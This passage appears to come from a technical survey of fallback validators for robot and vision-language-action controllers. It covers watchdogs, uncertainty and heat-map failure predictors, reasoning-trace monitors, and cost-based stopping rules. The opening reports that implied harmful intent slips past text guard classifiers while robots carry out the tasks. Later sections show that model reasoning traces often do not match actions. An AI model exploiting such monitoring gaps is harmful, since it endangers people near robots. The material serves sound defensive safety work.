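The last row resembles the cases Karne and Balaji (2026) studied in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They gave a vision-language-action model ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation and added a harmful reason, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Such a model produces only movements, so it can't refuse. It completed the tasks about 95% of the time, whether or not the reason was harmful. Three widely used programs that screen text for harmful requests flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the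 harm bluntly. They flagged only 0% to 6% of those that implied it, while human readers recognised the harm in 82%.

Stricter screening caught more of the implied cases but also caused more false alarms. Most of the programs had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to miss fewer than half of the implied cases. In a warehouse that gives its robots 2,000 instructions a day, that would be about 200 false alarms. The experiment covered only five tasks in one kitchen, but the weakness is likely to be general, because the programs react to an instruction's wording, while the harm comes from carrying it out.

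A second model in the same study completed none of the tasks, harmful or harmless, that came with a reason, because the extra sentence confused it. It would have looked perfectly safe if judged only by the number of harmful tasks it completed.

Motion checks also miss some of the dangers they are designed to catch. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, the robot touched a hazard in 13% of episodes with the command filter and 54% without it.

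For cases like the outdated map in the third row, the validator also needs to check whether the robot's information is reliable enough to act on. Or proposes subtracting the uncertainty in a distance from the distance itself, then comparing the result with the distance the robot needs. If the example robot measures 1.6 m of free aisle but the figure could be wrong by 0.3 m, the validator should count on 1.3 m and reject full speed. When a shelf blocks the view or the map is old, the uncertainty grows and the robot slows down without a separate rule for that situation.

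Some hazards need both a slow check that interprets the situation and a fast check on the robot's motion. Kim and colleagues cite the rule that a robot should not pour coffee too fast. Recognizing that the coffee is hot requires interpretation, but the limit applies to the motion. It is sensible for the slow check to set the limit before the task begins and for the fast check to enforce it.

A validator for a vision-language-action model can screen the instruction and test the movements the model produces. In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a model controls a robot in a manufacturing task by producing eight movements from one camera image. If one movement fails a check, the robot discards the rest, then requests a new sequence or halts. This is right because the later movements depend on the earlier ones.

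This robot takes no new picture until it finishes the sequence. If the example robot did the same with eight steps of 0.1 s, it would travel 1.28 m on old information, and a validator that checked only once per sequence would have to reject full speed within 2.54 m of an obstacle. Checking every step against a fresh scanner reading brings the limit back to 1.42 m.

The validator can also compare the planned movement with the instruction. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a driving model with a Simplex system, which switches controllers when the planned path conflicts with the navigation command, for instance when the path bends right but the car should turn left. The fallback controller is a rule-based driver in a simulator, with access to the true position of every road user. A real car doesn't have this information, so the fallback would be less dependable on a road.

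### When the validator crashes or answers late

A crashed validator can't send a rejection, so the switch should require a fresh approval for every interval and start the fallback controller when one fails to arrive. A wireless emergency stop needs the same principle, with the robot stopping when the signal is lost. Nesti and colleagues apply it to the planner, using a monitor that registers a fault if the neural network doesn't answer on time.

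For the example robot, each approval would expire after 0.1 s. The 1.42 m limit already allows for a validator that crashes just after approving, because the switch detects the missing approval at the next check and the robot starts braking then. Tolerating one missing approval raises the limit by 0.16 m to 1.58 m.

Tolerating a single late answer may be worthwhile. If one answer in 10,000 is late, a robot that checks ten times a second and stops at every late answer will stop falsely about every 17 minutes. If it stops only after two late answers in a row, and the delays are independent, it will stop falsely about every four months. But late answers, like lost radio messages, tend to come in clusters, so engineers should measure the delays under heavy load before choosing a limit.

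The rejection can also fail to reach the motors. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics for warehouse robots that travel at up to 2 m/s. In one scenario, radio interference blocks a stop command, the watchdog timer does not trip, and the robot keeps driving. In another, the delay grows from 22 to 180 ms because 50 robots share a system designed for 20. The extra 158 ms would use up 0.25 m of the example robot's 0.3 m clearance.

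Negri's proposed supervisor, still in development, waits 10 ms for an acknowledgement of each safety command and resends the command up to three times if none arrives. It is meant to deliver every command within 50 ms, in which time the example robot travels 0.08 m. The sender can detect a lost command from the missing acknowledgement, but resending won't help if the link is dead, so the robot has to stop by itself when approvals stop arriving.

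When a check crashes, the right response depends on which check it is. If the motion check crashes, the robot should brake at once. If a language model that checks plans crashes but the motion check is still running, the robot can usually finish the step the model has already approved and then wait. Braking hard in the middle of an aisle because a plan for the next hour hasn't been approved would be a false stop.

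A validator may also keep running but accept every decision, for example after a faulty update. Its answers still arrive on time, so the switch does not intervene. Engineers can catch this by regularly submitting a decision that the validator must reject, such as driving at full speed towards an obstacle 1 m away, without letting the test command reach the motors.

A shared part can also disable the validator and the planner together, so *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls for analyzing everything the parts of a Simplex system share. The switch is the most important shared part because every handover passes through it. On the example robot, the switch should need power to keep the planner connected, so that the spring-applied brakes engage if it loses power.

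## Letting an explanation trigger the fallback

A fallback validator can respond to explanations as well as instructions, plans and movements, if a program first turns the explanation, such as a heat map, scene description or reasoning trace, into a score. If the score crosses a threshold, the validator slows the robot or hands control to the fallback controller. An explanation in words allows a more specific response than a heat map, but it usually takes longer to produce and check.

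### Predicting errors from heat maps

A heat map (also called a saliency map or attention map) is an image, so a second network can learn from it. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried this with PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from one camera image. They made a heat map for each image and calculated how far PilotNet's angle was from the recorded one. A second network with the same structure learned to predict that error from the heat map alone. A well-trained driving network makes too few large errors to learn from, so they deliberately used a weak version of PilotNet to make the training maps.

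In use, the second network alerts the driver whenever it predicts an error of more than five degrees. The table shows the share of errors above that limit that it caught, and how the same network did when trained on camera images instead.

| Steering angle | From heat maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

Heat maps helped most on gentle bends, but even there the network missed more than half of the errors. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also give no false alarm rate, so the detection rates are hard to judge, because a network that raised the alarm at every image would catch every error.

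ThirdEye, a later system, needs no examples of errors. This is an advantage because nobody can collect examples of every way a car might fail. As Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, describe it, the system learns from normal driving and works in three steps:

1. For each camera image, ThirdEye calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. The result is noisy, so it repeats the calculation on 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages the maps.
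2. It reduces the map to one suspicion score. The score can be the map's average brightness or its average change since the previous map. It can also come from a network that has learned to compress and rebuild normal maps. That network rebuilds unfamiliar maps badly, and the size of its error is the score.
3. It takes the highest score in each second and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of scores from normal driving would exceed it.

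The test set contained 349 cases of a simulated car leaving the road at 30 mph. Some runs took place in rain, fog, snow or darkness, and others used driving networks with deliberate training faults. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead when its score was based on changes in the map. The example robot needs only one second to stop, so three seconds would be plenty of warning. But only 44% of the alarms were correct, and a 5% false alarm rate would stop the robot about every 20 seconds in normal operation.

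### Heat maps against plain uncertainty

Two of ThirdEye's developers later compared it with a more direct source of warnings, the driving network's own uncertainty. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of the network from different random starting points. The more the copies' steering angles for an image differ, the higher the uncertainty. They also tested dropout, which runs a single network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The comparison included SelfOracle, an older program that detects unfamiliar camera images.

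The table gives averages over three sets of simulated drives and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. The combined score counts a missed failure much more heavily than a false alarm.

| Method | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76 |
| 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 90 |
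| 10 networks | 96% | 79% | 92 |
| 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 94 |

All methods did worse when they had to predict failures earlier. Three seconds ahead, ThirdEye predicted 82% of the failures and the group of ten networks predicted 88%. ThirdEye also did worse than in the original study. Grewal and colleagues divided the drives into one-second windows differently and counted 265 failures instead of 349, which may explain part of the difference.

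ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the groups of networks, because it has to calculate a heat map for every image. Five networks together need 2.5 ms per image. If the comparison used that figure, ThirdEye needs about 0.26 s per image, and the example robot travels 0.42 m in that time.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Grewal and colleagues had to retrain the driving network to build their groups, while ThirdEye examined the original one. The tests also used only one small network in one simulator. Still, the gap is large enough that disagreement between networks looks like the better trigger. The heat map may be more useful afterwards, to a person investigating why the robot stopped.

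In both methods, the suspicion score can show that something is unusual but not what it is, so the validator can only respond in a general way, by slowing or stopping the robot. The score doesn't indicate whether the robot should wait in the aisle or leave it.

### Comparing the scene with past scenes

A description in words gives the robot more to go on. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe AESOP, a system that combines a fast check with a slow one:

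1. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image and where they are, for example "another drone on the red box".
2. A small language model turns this description into an embedding, a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. AESOP compares the embedding with stored ones from scenes in which the robot worked normally.
4. If nothing stored is similar enough, the robot starts moving in a way that keeps several escape paths open, and a large language model receives the description.
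5. The large model answers that the robot can carry on, or names the escape it should take.

The first three steps take about 0.05 s on a computer small enough for a drone, so AESOP can repeat them roughly 20 times a second. The large model takes seconds, but the robot queries it only after an alert.

In its simplest form, the score for a scene is:

score = −(similarity to the most similar stored scene)

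The similarity is 1 for a perfect match, so familiar scenes score close to −1 and unfamiliar ones score higher. To set the threshold, AESOP scores every stored scene against all the others. The threshold is the lowest score that is at least as high as a chosen share of them, such as 95%. With 1,000 stored aisle scenes, that would be the 950th-lowest score.

Suppose the threshold is −0.90. An aisle with a pallet in an unusual place might have a closest match of 0.93, so it scores −0.93 and passes. An aisle with an overturned forklift might have a closest match of only 0.81. Its score of −0.81 is above the threshold and triggers an alert.

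This comparison can be more accurate than asking a large model directly. In a text-only test with air taxis, a small embedding model correctly classified 93% of scenes as normal or unusual, while GPT-4 was correct on 86% even with step-by-step reasoning. The embedding model had the advantage of a large store of normal scenes. When the researchers tested image embeddings on simulated roads missing from the store, 57% of normal scenes triggered an alert. A warehouse robot would therefore need new stored scenes whenever someone rearranged the shelves.

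The result also depends on the description. In simulated driving scenes, the larger of two embedding models was right 94% of the time when it received a correct list of objects. With the object detector's list, its accuracy fell to 70% at best. The simulator's artificial look partly caused the drop, because the detector sometimes described a real stop sign as "an image of a stop sign". But a detector that misses the overturned forklift would cause the same problem in a real warehouse, since neither language model would receive any information about it.

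### Keeping the escape paths open

An alert is of little use if the robot can no longer reach safety by the time the large model responds. AESOP therefore plans several paths at once, one to the goal and one to each recovery region, where the robot can remain safely. During normal operation, all the paths must share their first step, so the robot can still reach at least one recovery region after taking it.

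After an alert, the escape paths must stay identical for as long as the large model may take to respond. The robot follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down, and doesn't have to choose between the paths until they separate.

Suppose the example robot can escape either by stopping or by turning into a side aisle 5 m ahead, and the answer may take 4.3 s. At full speed it would travel 6.9 m in that time and pass the aisle. To keep both options, it must average no more than about 1.15 m/s while it waits.

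The latency bound is the longest time allowed for an answer. If it is too short, the robot may pass the point where the paths separate before it has an answer, and if it is too long, the robot slows down more than it needs to. In simulation, Sinha and colleagues used 1.5 s, based on published response times for GPT-4. For a real drone, they sent 500 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet. The answers took 3.1 s on average, and the researchers set the bound at 4.3 s, which covered 95% of them.

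By that measure, about one answer in 20 would arrive too late. No answer arrived late in the drone's few flights, and the researchers don't specify what the robot should do if one does. The simplest solution is to choose a default escape in advance and take it when time runs out. A Simplex system's switch does the same when an approval doesn't arrive.

If the answer arrives in time and the robot moves as its model predicts, AESOP is proven to keep the robot within its limits and bring it to the chosen recovery region within the planning period, which was 4 s in the simulation. In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous event, the drone reached that region every time. A version that kept escape paths open but ignored the delay before the answer succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning an escape only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

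These figures measure whether the drone reached the region the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. In the air taxi test, GPT-4 selected an escape in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. It would therefore have treated about one in nine dangerous cases as harmless, even after the fast check had flagged them.

The researchers also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box in a cluttered room:

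| Situation | What the drone did |
|---|---|
| Familiar clutter on the floor | Landed on the red box |
| Another drone on the red box | Backed away and landed on a blue box |
| Drones on both boxes | Flew to a holding area and hovered |
| An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor | Slowed down, then landed on the red box when the language model judged the keyboard harmless |

The flights show that the parts work together on a real machine. There were too few to estimate how often AESOP would choose correctly, and the drone flew at no more than 1 m/s.

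### Scoring a reasoning trace as the model writes it

The model writes its reasoning trace before choosing an action, which gives another chance to intervene. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUST, a monitor that estimates after every word whether the finished trace will be correct. TRUST is a separate model that receives the camera images and the words written so far, but not the planner's internal calculations.

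To train the monitor, the researchers had a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 write six traces for each scene, and they kept the scenes in which the traces contradicted each other. Claude Opus 5, a large model that can interpret images, marked a trace as correct if the images supported all its claims and it proposed suitable behaviour, and as wrong otherwise. The monitor learned from about 49,000 marked traces to estimate the probability that an unfinished trace would turn out correct.

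When this probability falls below a threshold, TRUST steers the text. It takes the ten most likely next words and multiplies the probability of each by:

exp(β × (score of this word − average score of the ten))

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the trace will be correct if it continues with that word. β sets the strength of the steering and is 15 for the driving model. Suppose there are only two candidates, "proceed" at 75% and "stop" at 25%. If "stop" scores 0.1 above the average and "proceed" 0.1 below it, TRUST multiplies the probability of "stop" by about 4.5 and that of "proceed" by about 0.22. After rescaling, "stop" has a probability of 87%.

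In one scene, the car was approaching a junction in the left-turn lane, where the arrow was yellow but the light for traffic going straight was green. Alpamayo's own trace called for accelerating because of the green light. When the researchers replaced it with one that mentioned the arrow and called for stopping, the car slowed down.

On 730 new driving traces, the monitor agreed with the judge in 88.9% of cases. It flagged 86.4% of the wrong traces and 10.3% of the correct ones. Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, but turned 5.6% of the correct traces into wrong ones. On a sample of 100 scenes, a stricter judge from another company marked 67.8% of the traces as correct before steering and 79.5% after. By that judge's standard, the monitor caught only 71.2% of the wrong traces.

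The researchers then let the model drive through 888 simulated scenes. They counted 300 of these as hard because the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route.

| Scenes | Collisions without steering | Collisions with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hard scenes | 46 (15.33%) | 32 (10.67%) |
| Other 588 scenes | 98 (16.7%) | 104 (17.7%) |
| All 888 scenes | 144 (16.22%) | 136 (15.32%) |

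Collisions fell by a statistically significant 30.4% on the hard scenes. The drop across all scenes was not significant, and the easier scenes had six more collisions than without steering, which could well be chance. The hard scenes were chosen by the unsteered car's mistakes, and that alone could make any second attempt look better. But a rival method that generated four traces and used the one with the highest monitor score had as many collisions on these scenes as the unsteered car, which makes it more likely that the steering itself helped.

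The improvement seems to come partly from the car driving more cautiously. On the hard scenes, steering more than doubled the number of statements about braking, and the car's average speed moved closer to that of the recorded drive.

### When better reasoning changes nothing

Karnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. TRUST again improved the reasoning. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 simulated episodes fell from 78.86% to 78.26%, because steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

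The arm mostly didn't do what its trace described. When the unsteered model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Steering raised the share of matching movements only to 14.0%.

The researchers also replaced the traces outright in 100 episodes:

| Trace given to the arm | Task success |
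|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct one | 89% |
| One with the actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the arm's own reasoning was statistically significant. The replacements changed some gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text described. A trace like this is not very faithful, so we can't expect correcting it to correct the movement.

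### What a stop would add

TRUST changes the model's reasoning trace and then lets the model act. If the steered trace is still wrong, or the model ignores it, the car or arm moves anyway. A fallback validator could instead use the same score to withhold approval and let the fallback controller slow or stop the robot. This would work even on a model that doesn't follow its own reasoning, because the stop acts directly on the motors.

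Triggering a stop is also easier than steering, because it only requires detecting a wrong trace, not repairing it. The published percentages for the 730 driving traces correspond to the following counts.

| Response to a flagged trace | Wrong traces the car acts on | Correct traces that make the validator slow or stop the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 0 |
| Steering | 73 | 0 |
| Slowing or stopping | 24 | 57 |

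Steering never stops the car, but it can make a correct trace wrong, and about 31 of the 73 wrong traces it leaves were correct beforehand. With stopping, the car would act on about a third as many wrong traces as with steering, but it would also make 57 false stops. False stops should be rarer in ordinary driving, because the training data came from scenes in which the model had contradicted itself and the test scenes were probably similar. A car should usually slow down rather than stop in its lane.

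Steering favours the words that the monitor scores highly, and Karnik and colleagues warn that strong steering may exploit the monitor's errors. A high score is therefore weaker evidence after steering than before. If a robot steers first and stops only when the finished trace still has a low score, a second monitor that played no part in the steering would be a better basis for deciding whether to stop.

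Stopping the arm would work mechanically but might not be worthwhile. The judge marked 42.8% of the arm's traces as wrong, yet the arm completed 79% of its tasks. A validator that stopped it at every trace marked wrong would interrupt many movements that were about to succeed.

### Matching actions to the stated plan

TRUST is meant to make the model's reasoning correct, and it leaves the action to the model. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, starting from the observation that a model often writes a correct plan but then makes the wrong movements. For example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm reaches for the cream cheese.

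After the model writes the next step of its plan, the system generates ten possible sequences of movements and simulates how each would end. GPT-4o then compares the final image of each simulation with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that matches. A decision with ten sequences takes 347 ms.

In simulated kitchen and table tasks, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar tasks, the method beat earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's position, success dropped to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next best method.

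The method can only choose among the movements the model proposes. If each candidate had a 20% chance of matching the plan, independently of the others, at least one of ten would match 89% of the time. If the chance were only 2%, at least one would match 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues name this as a limit of their approach, but the lack of a match could also be a good reason for the validator to reject all ten candidates and call the fallback controller.

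The experiments also relied on the simulator to predict each outcome exactly. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could make a bad movement look good. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when the gripper hides the object. Finally, the method does not check the plan itself, so if the plan is to pass a blind corner at full speed, it will pick the movement most likely to do that.

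A wheeled robot can make a simpler comparison without simulation. Karnik and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo followed its own reasoning by searching the traces for phrases such as "slow down", "stop" and "yield" and measuring whether the car then slowed. The example robot's validator could apply the same test to each command before it reaches the motors, and reject 1.6 m/s if the trace contains "slow down". This takes almost no time, but it misses any danger that isn't in the trace.

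### The cost of waiting for a slow check

With TRUST's steering, Alpamayo takes 2.27 s on a powerful data-centre processor to write its trace and choose an action, and steering accounts for nearly half of that time. A monitor that only raised an alarm would be faster, and it could raise the alarm before the trace was finished. But 2.27 s is realistic for a check that involves a large model, and in that time the example robot travels 3.6 m at full speed.

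The switching rule from the Simplex architecture gives the speed at which the robot can afford to wait. The distance it covers during the check, the 0.2 s delay and braking, plus the 0.3 m clearance, must fit into the free space ahead. With 3 m clear:

0.3 + v × (2.27 + 0.2) + v²/4 = 3

The solution is about 1.0 m/s, so the robot must slow to that speed before the check begins. If it is still moving at 1.6 m/s then, it has to brake to about 0.9 m/s while it waits, because it has already used up some of the space. To wait at full speed, it would need 4.9 m of clear aisle.

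The table applies the same rule to the other checks, again with 3 m clear.

| Check | Time | Distance at 1.6 m/s | Highest safe speed while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP's scene comparison | 0.05 s | 0.08 m | 1.6 m/s (full speed) |
| Matching ten actions to the plan | 0.35 s | 0.56 m | 1.6 m/s (full speed) |
| Complete step with TRUST | 2.27 s | 3.6 m | 1.0 m/s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AESOP's latency bound | 4.3 s | 6.9 m | 0.6 m/s |
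| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, average | 18.9 s | 30 m | 0.14 m/s |

Waiting also delays the robot when the alert turns out to be harmless. If the robot slows from 1.6 to 0.9 m/s for a 2.27 s check and then speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about one second. If it stops and waits, it loses 2.3 s. Slowing down is the better first response if there is enough space ahead. A robot that ran the slow check continuously would have to stay below 1.0 m/s wherever it had only 3 m of clear aisle, so it makes sense to start the check only after a fast alert, as AESOP does.

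These calculations assume that whatever is ahead stands still. A person who steps out 2 m in front of the robot and keeps walking towards it would collide with it after 0.7 s, before a 2.27 s check could finish. The protective stop must therefore stay active during the check, and a reassuring answer from the language model may cancel only the slowdown that the explanation check requested.

An explanation is more useful for hazards that the robot can detect several seconds ahead, such as an overturned forklift at the far end of an aisle. Even then, some checks take so long that the robot gains little by moving while it waits. At 0.14 m/s, it would cover less than 3 m before GPT-4 responded, so it might as well stop and call a person.

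## Deciding how far an explanation can be trusted as a trigger

An explanation that arrives in time can still be wrong about what the robot will do. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that wrote it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up. The robot arm in the TRUST experiments completed most of its tasks even though many of its reasoning traces were wrong. A validator that read only the text would have approved the car's plan and repeatedly stopped the arm.

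### What faithfulness means

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model selected its action. A reasoning trace can have either property without the other.

One strict definition of faithfulness applies to a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then plans a path. The model's trace is faithful if the camera image can affect the path only through the earlier steps. To test this, a researcher could change the named manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right" and leave the image unchanged. A model with a faithful trace would then plan a right turn. If it stayed in its lane, the image would still be affecting the path in some way that bypasses those steps.

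Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical as a training goal, so they trained a second model, a critic, to check five links. The image must support the description, the description must support the justification, and the justification must support the manoeuvre. The path must then match both the manoeuvre and the justification. A faithful trace passes all five checks, but so could an unfaithful one if the model selected the path some other way and generated a matching explanation.

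They compared several ways of training a driving model on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Traces that pass all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.1 m |
| Examples, then rewards for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.2 m |
| Examples, then rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 4.3 m |

Rewarding consistency reduced accuracy only slightly, but about four in ten traces still contained a mismatch. The true improvement may be smaller than the measured one, because the large model that scored the results also supplied the labels used to train the critic.

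The researchers then painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency recognised and correctly responded to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the difference could be chance. The consistency-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2%. None of the models had trained on artificial images, which may have lowered all the scores. Still, a robot most needs warnings about unfamiliar dangers like these, and the text usually didn't provide them.

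### Changing the trace and watching the action

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly tested four driving models by replacing the decision in each reasoning trace with a different one and measuring how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, and blanked the cameras for comparison.

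Alpamayo 1.5 responded most strongly to a changed decision. Its path moved by 0.64 m on average, about 19% of the 3.28 m it moved when the cameras were blank. On the same scenes, the path of another model, AutoVLA, moved by 0.26 m when the decision changed and by 0.67 m when the text was removed. AutoVLA's path seems to depend more on the presence of text than on the text's meaning.

The researchers also compared the direction stated in each unedited trace with the direction of the path. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The measure is rough, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up further right. This may explain part of Alpamayo's poor result.

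AutoVLA's text therefore describes its direction well, even though changing the text has little effect on the action. This is a problem for a system like TRUST, which corrects the text to correct the action. A validator that only raises an alarm can work with text that predicts the action without causing it, but the prediction may fail in situations unlike the training data.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for the weak link, which is that driving models can plan well from shortcuts, such as data about the car's own motion and route, without relying on their written reasoning. Removing the reasoning from training barely changed the quality of the plans, but removing the motion and route data reduced it sharply. A model that received this data but no camera images, and wrote no reasoning, planned as well as or better than one with everything.

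Some statements in a trace do affect the action. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed object names in the instruction, the trace or both. They tested DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model that had done as well with gibberish as with its own reasoning, on ten simulated tasks with 600 attempts per row.

| Instruction | Trace | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
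| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the text identifies the goal. In three other groups of tasks, where the goal depended less on the text, wrong names in the trace reduced success by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

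Faithfulness can therefore vary within a single trace. For this arm, the object names in the trace influence the movement, but "grasp" and "release" mostly don't. A validator could reasonably reject a trace if the object named in it differs from the one in the instruction, but it shouldn't rely on statements about the gripper. Engineers would have to run such tests for each model and each type of statement before choosing which statements the validator may respond to.

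### Looking inside the planner

A monitor can also read the planner's internal activity instead of the text. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether this helps, using VAD, a model that plans a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images. One monitor received VAD's internal activity, and another received only the car's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path.

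The monitors were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed plan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good plan. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Failure to predict | Internal activity | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path differs from the human driver's by more than 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
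| Path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Path comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

The internal activity predicted failures, but adding it to the simpler monitor brought no statistically clear improvement. The first row favours the simpler monitor because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. The other two rows are a stricter test because they depend on road edges and road users, which the simpler monitor has no data about, but the internal activity gave no clear advantage there either. Both monitors were weakest at predicting close passes, the failure most relevant to stopping.

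The result depends on comparing the internal monitor with a strong baseline. For a slightly broader definition of failure, the internal monitor scored 0.844, higher than the car's state with the command (0.753) or the planned path with the command (0.815). The state, path and command together scored 0.900. Without that last comparison, looking inside the planner would have seemed worthwhile.

A heat map also comes from inside the network, so its designer should have to show that it improves a monitor that already has the robot's speed and planned path. Advani and colleagues didn't include heat maps in their audit, so it doesn't show that heat maps fail this test. They tested two models with fairly simple monitors on recorded drives, and a more sophisticated monitor might extract more information.

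Internal activity may be more useful if people can interpret it. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split the activity of vision-language-action models into features and named those that reliably matched a concept. If "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the gripper is probably closing too early.

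The researchers also changed these features directly. When they forced a feature on in one model, OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 types of movement. In another, π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way, even though the feature normally predicted the movement correctly. Such a feature can still provide a warning, but engineers shouldn't assume that turning it up or down will correct the robot's movement.

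In simulation with π0.5, a monitor based on the named features caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor using all the internal activity caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. The comparison left out a monitor given only the robot's state and planned movements, so it does not settle the question raised by the audit. The written diagnoses named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On a real robot, the main monitors' results were too uncertain to rule out chance.

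### How many alarms would be false

Hazards are rare in normal operation, so even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. TRUST's monitor flagged 86.4% of wrong driving traces and 10.3% of correct ones. Suppose a monitor detects hazards at the same rates, and one decision in 1,000 is hazardous:

- True alarms per 1,000 decisions: 1 × 0.864 = 0.864
- False alarms per 1,000 decisions: 999 × 0.103 = 102.9

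In the TRUST test, about 73% of the flags were correct, because 24% of the traces were wrong. With one hazard in 1,000 decisions, the monitor would raise about 119 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. With one in 100,000, it would raise about 12,000 false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be true at one hazard in 1,000, the monitor could flag only about one harmless decision in 1,160.

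The rates may also be too optimistic for this purpose, because they measure agreement with a model that judged the reasoning, not how well the monitor detects physical hazards.

Frequent checks add to the problem. A monitor that checks 20 times a second and flags 5% of harmless scenes raises one false flag a second on average. The validator can wait for several flags in a row, as Ahmed and colleagues do. If the flags were independent, requiring three would reduce false alarms to about one every seven minutes. The example robot would travel another 0.16 m while waiting for the second and third flags. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so an oddly placed pallet may cause a flag in every image until the robot has passed it.

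Small trials can't show that false alarms are rare enough. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports no false recovery triggers in 40 real-world trials of a packing task, in which the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures. That result is still compatible with a false trigger in about 7% of trials, or about 70 false triggers a day in a warehouse that runs 1,000 such tasks daily.

### Whether a flag should slow or stop the robot

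The right threshold depends on the cost of a miss, the cost of a false alarm and what the flag triggers. Ignoring the cost of justified interventions, the robot should intervene if the probability of a hazard, p, satisfies:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a missed hazard leads to a knocked-over pallet and three hours (10,800 s) of lost robot time. A stop that a person has to clear takes 300 s, so the robot should stop only if the probability of a hazard, p, is above 2.7%. Slowing down for a second check takes about 1 s, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 0.01%. When the monitor above raises a flag, p is 0.83%, which is high enough to slow the robot but not to stop it.

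The next table gives the expected cost per 1,000 decisions, one of which is hazardous. The stricter threshold, which is hypothetical, catches 60% of hazards and flags 1% of harmless decisions. For simplicity, we assume that either response always prevents the damage.

| Threshold | Every flag stops the robot | Every flag slows the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,800 s | 10,800 s |
| Catches 86.4%, flags 10.3% | 32,300 s | 1,600 s |
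| Catches 60%, flags 1% | 7,300 s | 4,300 s |

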